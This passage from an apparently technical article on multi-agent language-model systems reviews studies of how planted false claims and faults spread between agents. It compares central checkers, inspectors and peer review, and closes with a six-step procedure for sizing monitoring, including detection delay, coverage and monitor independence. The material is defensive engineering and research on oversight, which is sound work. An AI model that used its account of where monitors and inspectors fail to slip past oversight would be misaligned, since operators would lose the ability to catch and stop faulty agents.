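| Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central agent assigns and checks work | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Central agent plus some direct messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The 17.2 is an estimate, based on token counts, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. The third column, derived from the average success rates, shows a much smaller effect, and Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failures at about 1.1 to 1.3. Error amplification also did not significantly predict success once they accounted for other measures, such as efficiency.

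The independent agents did worst even though they had no links to one another, so cutting links does not necessarily reduce errors. It also prevents agents from correcting one another. The best arrangement depended heavily on the task. Teams with a central agent had an average score 81 percent higher than a single agent's on financial analysis, but every kind of team did worse than a single agent at Minecraft planning, by 39 to 70 percent. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination, and the largest teams had nine agents.

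#### Related experiments from 2026

Neither study seems to have a direct replication, and one later result at first looks like a contradiction. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 tasks more than 29,000 times. In most runs, they dropped, delayed or corrupted a message between agents. Flat systems succeeded in 53.0 percent of the runs with faults, compared with 3.3 percent for sequential systems and 3.2 percent for hierarchical ones.

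The labels mean different things in the two studies. In Zhou and colleagues' flat system, the worker's evidence also went directly to the agent that made the final decision, and the injected fault did not affect that copy. When the message handing over the evidence was lost, the flat system's success rate was about 66 points higher than the others'. When an earlier message was lost, the difference was under one point. So the experiment mainly shows the value of a spare path, which is an extra coupling. It also suggests that a better model is a poor substitute for a spare path, since switching to the flat system rescued 19 to 27 percent of failed runs, while switching models rescued less than 5 percent.

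Where an error enters a group of agents seems to matter more than what their arrangement is called. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) put factual errors into six arrangements of agents answering questions that draw on several documents. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input that all the agents shared, but by only about 2 to 4 points when it was in one agent's input.

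This makes shared inputs a good place to focus a limited number of checks. Choosing which agent receives extra evidence can also help. Yu and colleagues picked one agent based on measurements of how each agent responds to errors. This approach used 55 to 60 percent as many tokens as giving the evidence to every agent. Accuracy was 2 points lower with one model, 4 points higher with another, and more than 2 points lower with the third.

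### Whether a central checker contains errors or spreads them

A central agent can spread an error or limit it, depending on where the error starts. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false statement in two systems in which a central agent directs the workers. The infection rate was 100 percent in both systems when the statement started with the central agent, but 9.7 and 15.9 percent when it started with a worker.

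Suppose a system has one central agent and five workers, each equally likely to make the first mistake. If the infection rate is 100 percent when the central agent errs first and 9.7 percent when a worker does, the average is (100 + 5 × 9.7) ÷ 6, or about 25 percent. If the central agent makes half of the first mistakes, perhaps because it reads and summarises the most text, the average rises to 55 percent. Huang and colleagues also found that faults did more harm in the agent that hands out tasks. One coding system scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer.

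An agent other than the one giving orders can do the checking. Huang and colleagues added an inspector, which read and corrected every message, to a team of three coding agents. A faulty programmer had cut the team's score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the inspector brought it back to 74.4. Without the inspector, telling the agents to challenge one another's work brought it back to 70.7. When the researchers inserted errors directly into messages, mutual challenges worked better than the inspector (72.0 versus 67.7).

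The experiments did not test a faulty inspector. One that can rewrite every message could do as much damage as a faulty manager, so a safer design would let the inspector reject messages but not change them. A faulty inspector would then be unable to insert false claims, though the inspector could still block good work.

Merely giving an agent the role of reviewer may do little to stop errors from spreading. Xie and colleagues found that a planted error eventually reached every agent in five of the six systems they tested, even though some had agents with reviewing roles.

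### The case for keeping agents tightly coupled

Loosening the coupling has a drawback that no measure of how faults spread captures. Agents that know little of each other's work make decisions that don't fit together. Yan (2025) made this argument in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, written for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Suppose two agents share the job of copying the game Flappy Bird. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both agents the full instructions does not solve the problem, because each still makes choices about style that the other can't see.

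Yan concluded that agents should share their full history, not just messages, and that developers should usually use a single agent that does everything in sequence. In effect, Yan advises coupling the parts of a task as closely as possible. The planning results from Kim and colleagues support this advice for tasks in which each step depends on the last.

Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, partly revised this view. Cognition now uses several agents, as long as only one of them writes. The others read, advise or review, as most of the agents in Anthropic's research system do. Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, about 58 percent of them severe. It works best when it has not seen the coding agent's history. Yan's explanation is that the reviewer then has less text to take in and can question instructions that the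 coding agent accepted.

These are a vendor's figures for its own product, without a published comparison, but the distinction is useful. Decisions that have to fit together need shared context, but checking them is better done separately.

Links also let agents correct each other by comparing answers. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) works out when a network can have enough links for accuracy but few enough to contain errors. In the paper's example, each agent is right 65 percent of the time and takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours'. If the answers are independent, 90 percent accuracy requires 17 answers, so each agent needs at least 16 links.

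The example also assumes that a corrupted agent corrupts an average of 0.04 others per link. With 16 links, it corrupts an average of 0.64 others, so a false claim tends to die out. With 25 links, the average reaches 1, and the claim can keep going. Any number of links from 16 to 24 meets both aims. If agents accept false claims twice as readily, the average is 1.28 even with 16 links, and no number of links meets both aims. A check that halves the acceptance of false claims would make the same network workable again without removing any links.

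Extra links do not speed up the early spread if each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours, because adding neighbours weakens each link and the two effects cancel out. In a test with six copies of the model grok-4.3 that kept the amount per link the same, a false claim convinced an average of 0.67 neighbours when each agent had two links and 1.67 when each had five. The agents followed the stated reliability of each source in all 420 decisions, so the test confirms the arithmetic but gives little evidence about how agents spread their own mistakes. Real agents' errors also overlap, so 17 copies of one model would probably be less accurate than 17 independent voters.

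### A procedure for setting the requirement

An engineer can combine these methods to decide how much monitoring a system needs.

1. **Map the couplings.** List the messages, memories, tools and services that connect the components, and anything they all depend on, such as a single model or provider. Traces show which links are in use. Cutting a link in a test copy of the system shows whether the work needs it.
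2. **Estimate the speed of spread.** Plant a harmless, recognisable false claim in the test copy and count how many agents rely on it as time passes. Repeat this with the claim starting at a worker, at the central agent and in a shared input, since the results can differ greatly.
3. **Loosen what is cheap to loosen.** Compare the price of halving the growth rate with that of halving the response time, and buy the cheaper one until *g* × *T* is below the limit. Measure the quality of the agents' work after every change, because a system can become safer by becoming useless. Where a shared memory exposes every agent at once, check entries before any agent can read them.
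4. **Set the detection delay.** In the example with invented prices, the company slows the fault to one doubling every 20 minutes, which leaves about 100 minutes for the whole response. If people need 60 minutes to review an alert and 5 to stop the agents, the monitor has 35 minutes to collect its data and detect the fault.
5. **Set the coverage.** Record everything that crosses between compartments and every change to shared memory or shared inputs. Sampling is safer inside a compartment, where a missed fault can reach only a few agents.
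6. **Set the independence.** List what the monitor shares with the system, and separate whatever could disable both within the time allowed. Decide whether the agents stop or continue when the monitor fails, then test that by switching it off.

Adding agents or changing the model can alter the growth rate, so either is a reason to repeat the test in step 2.
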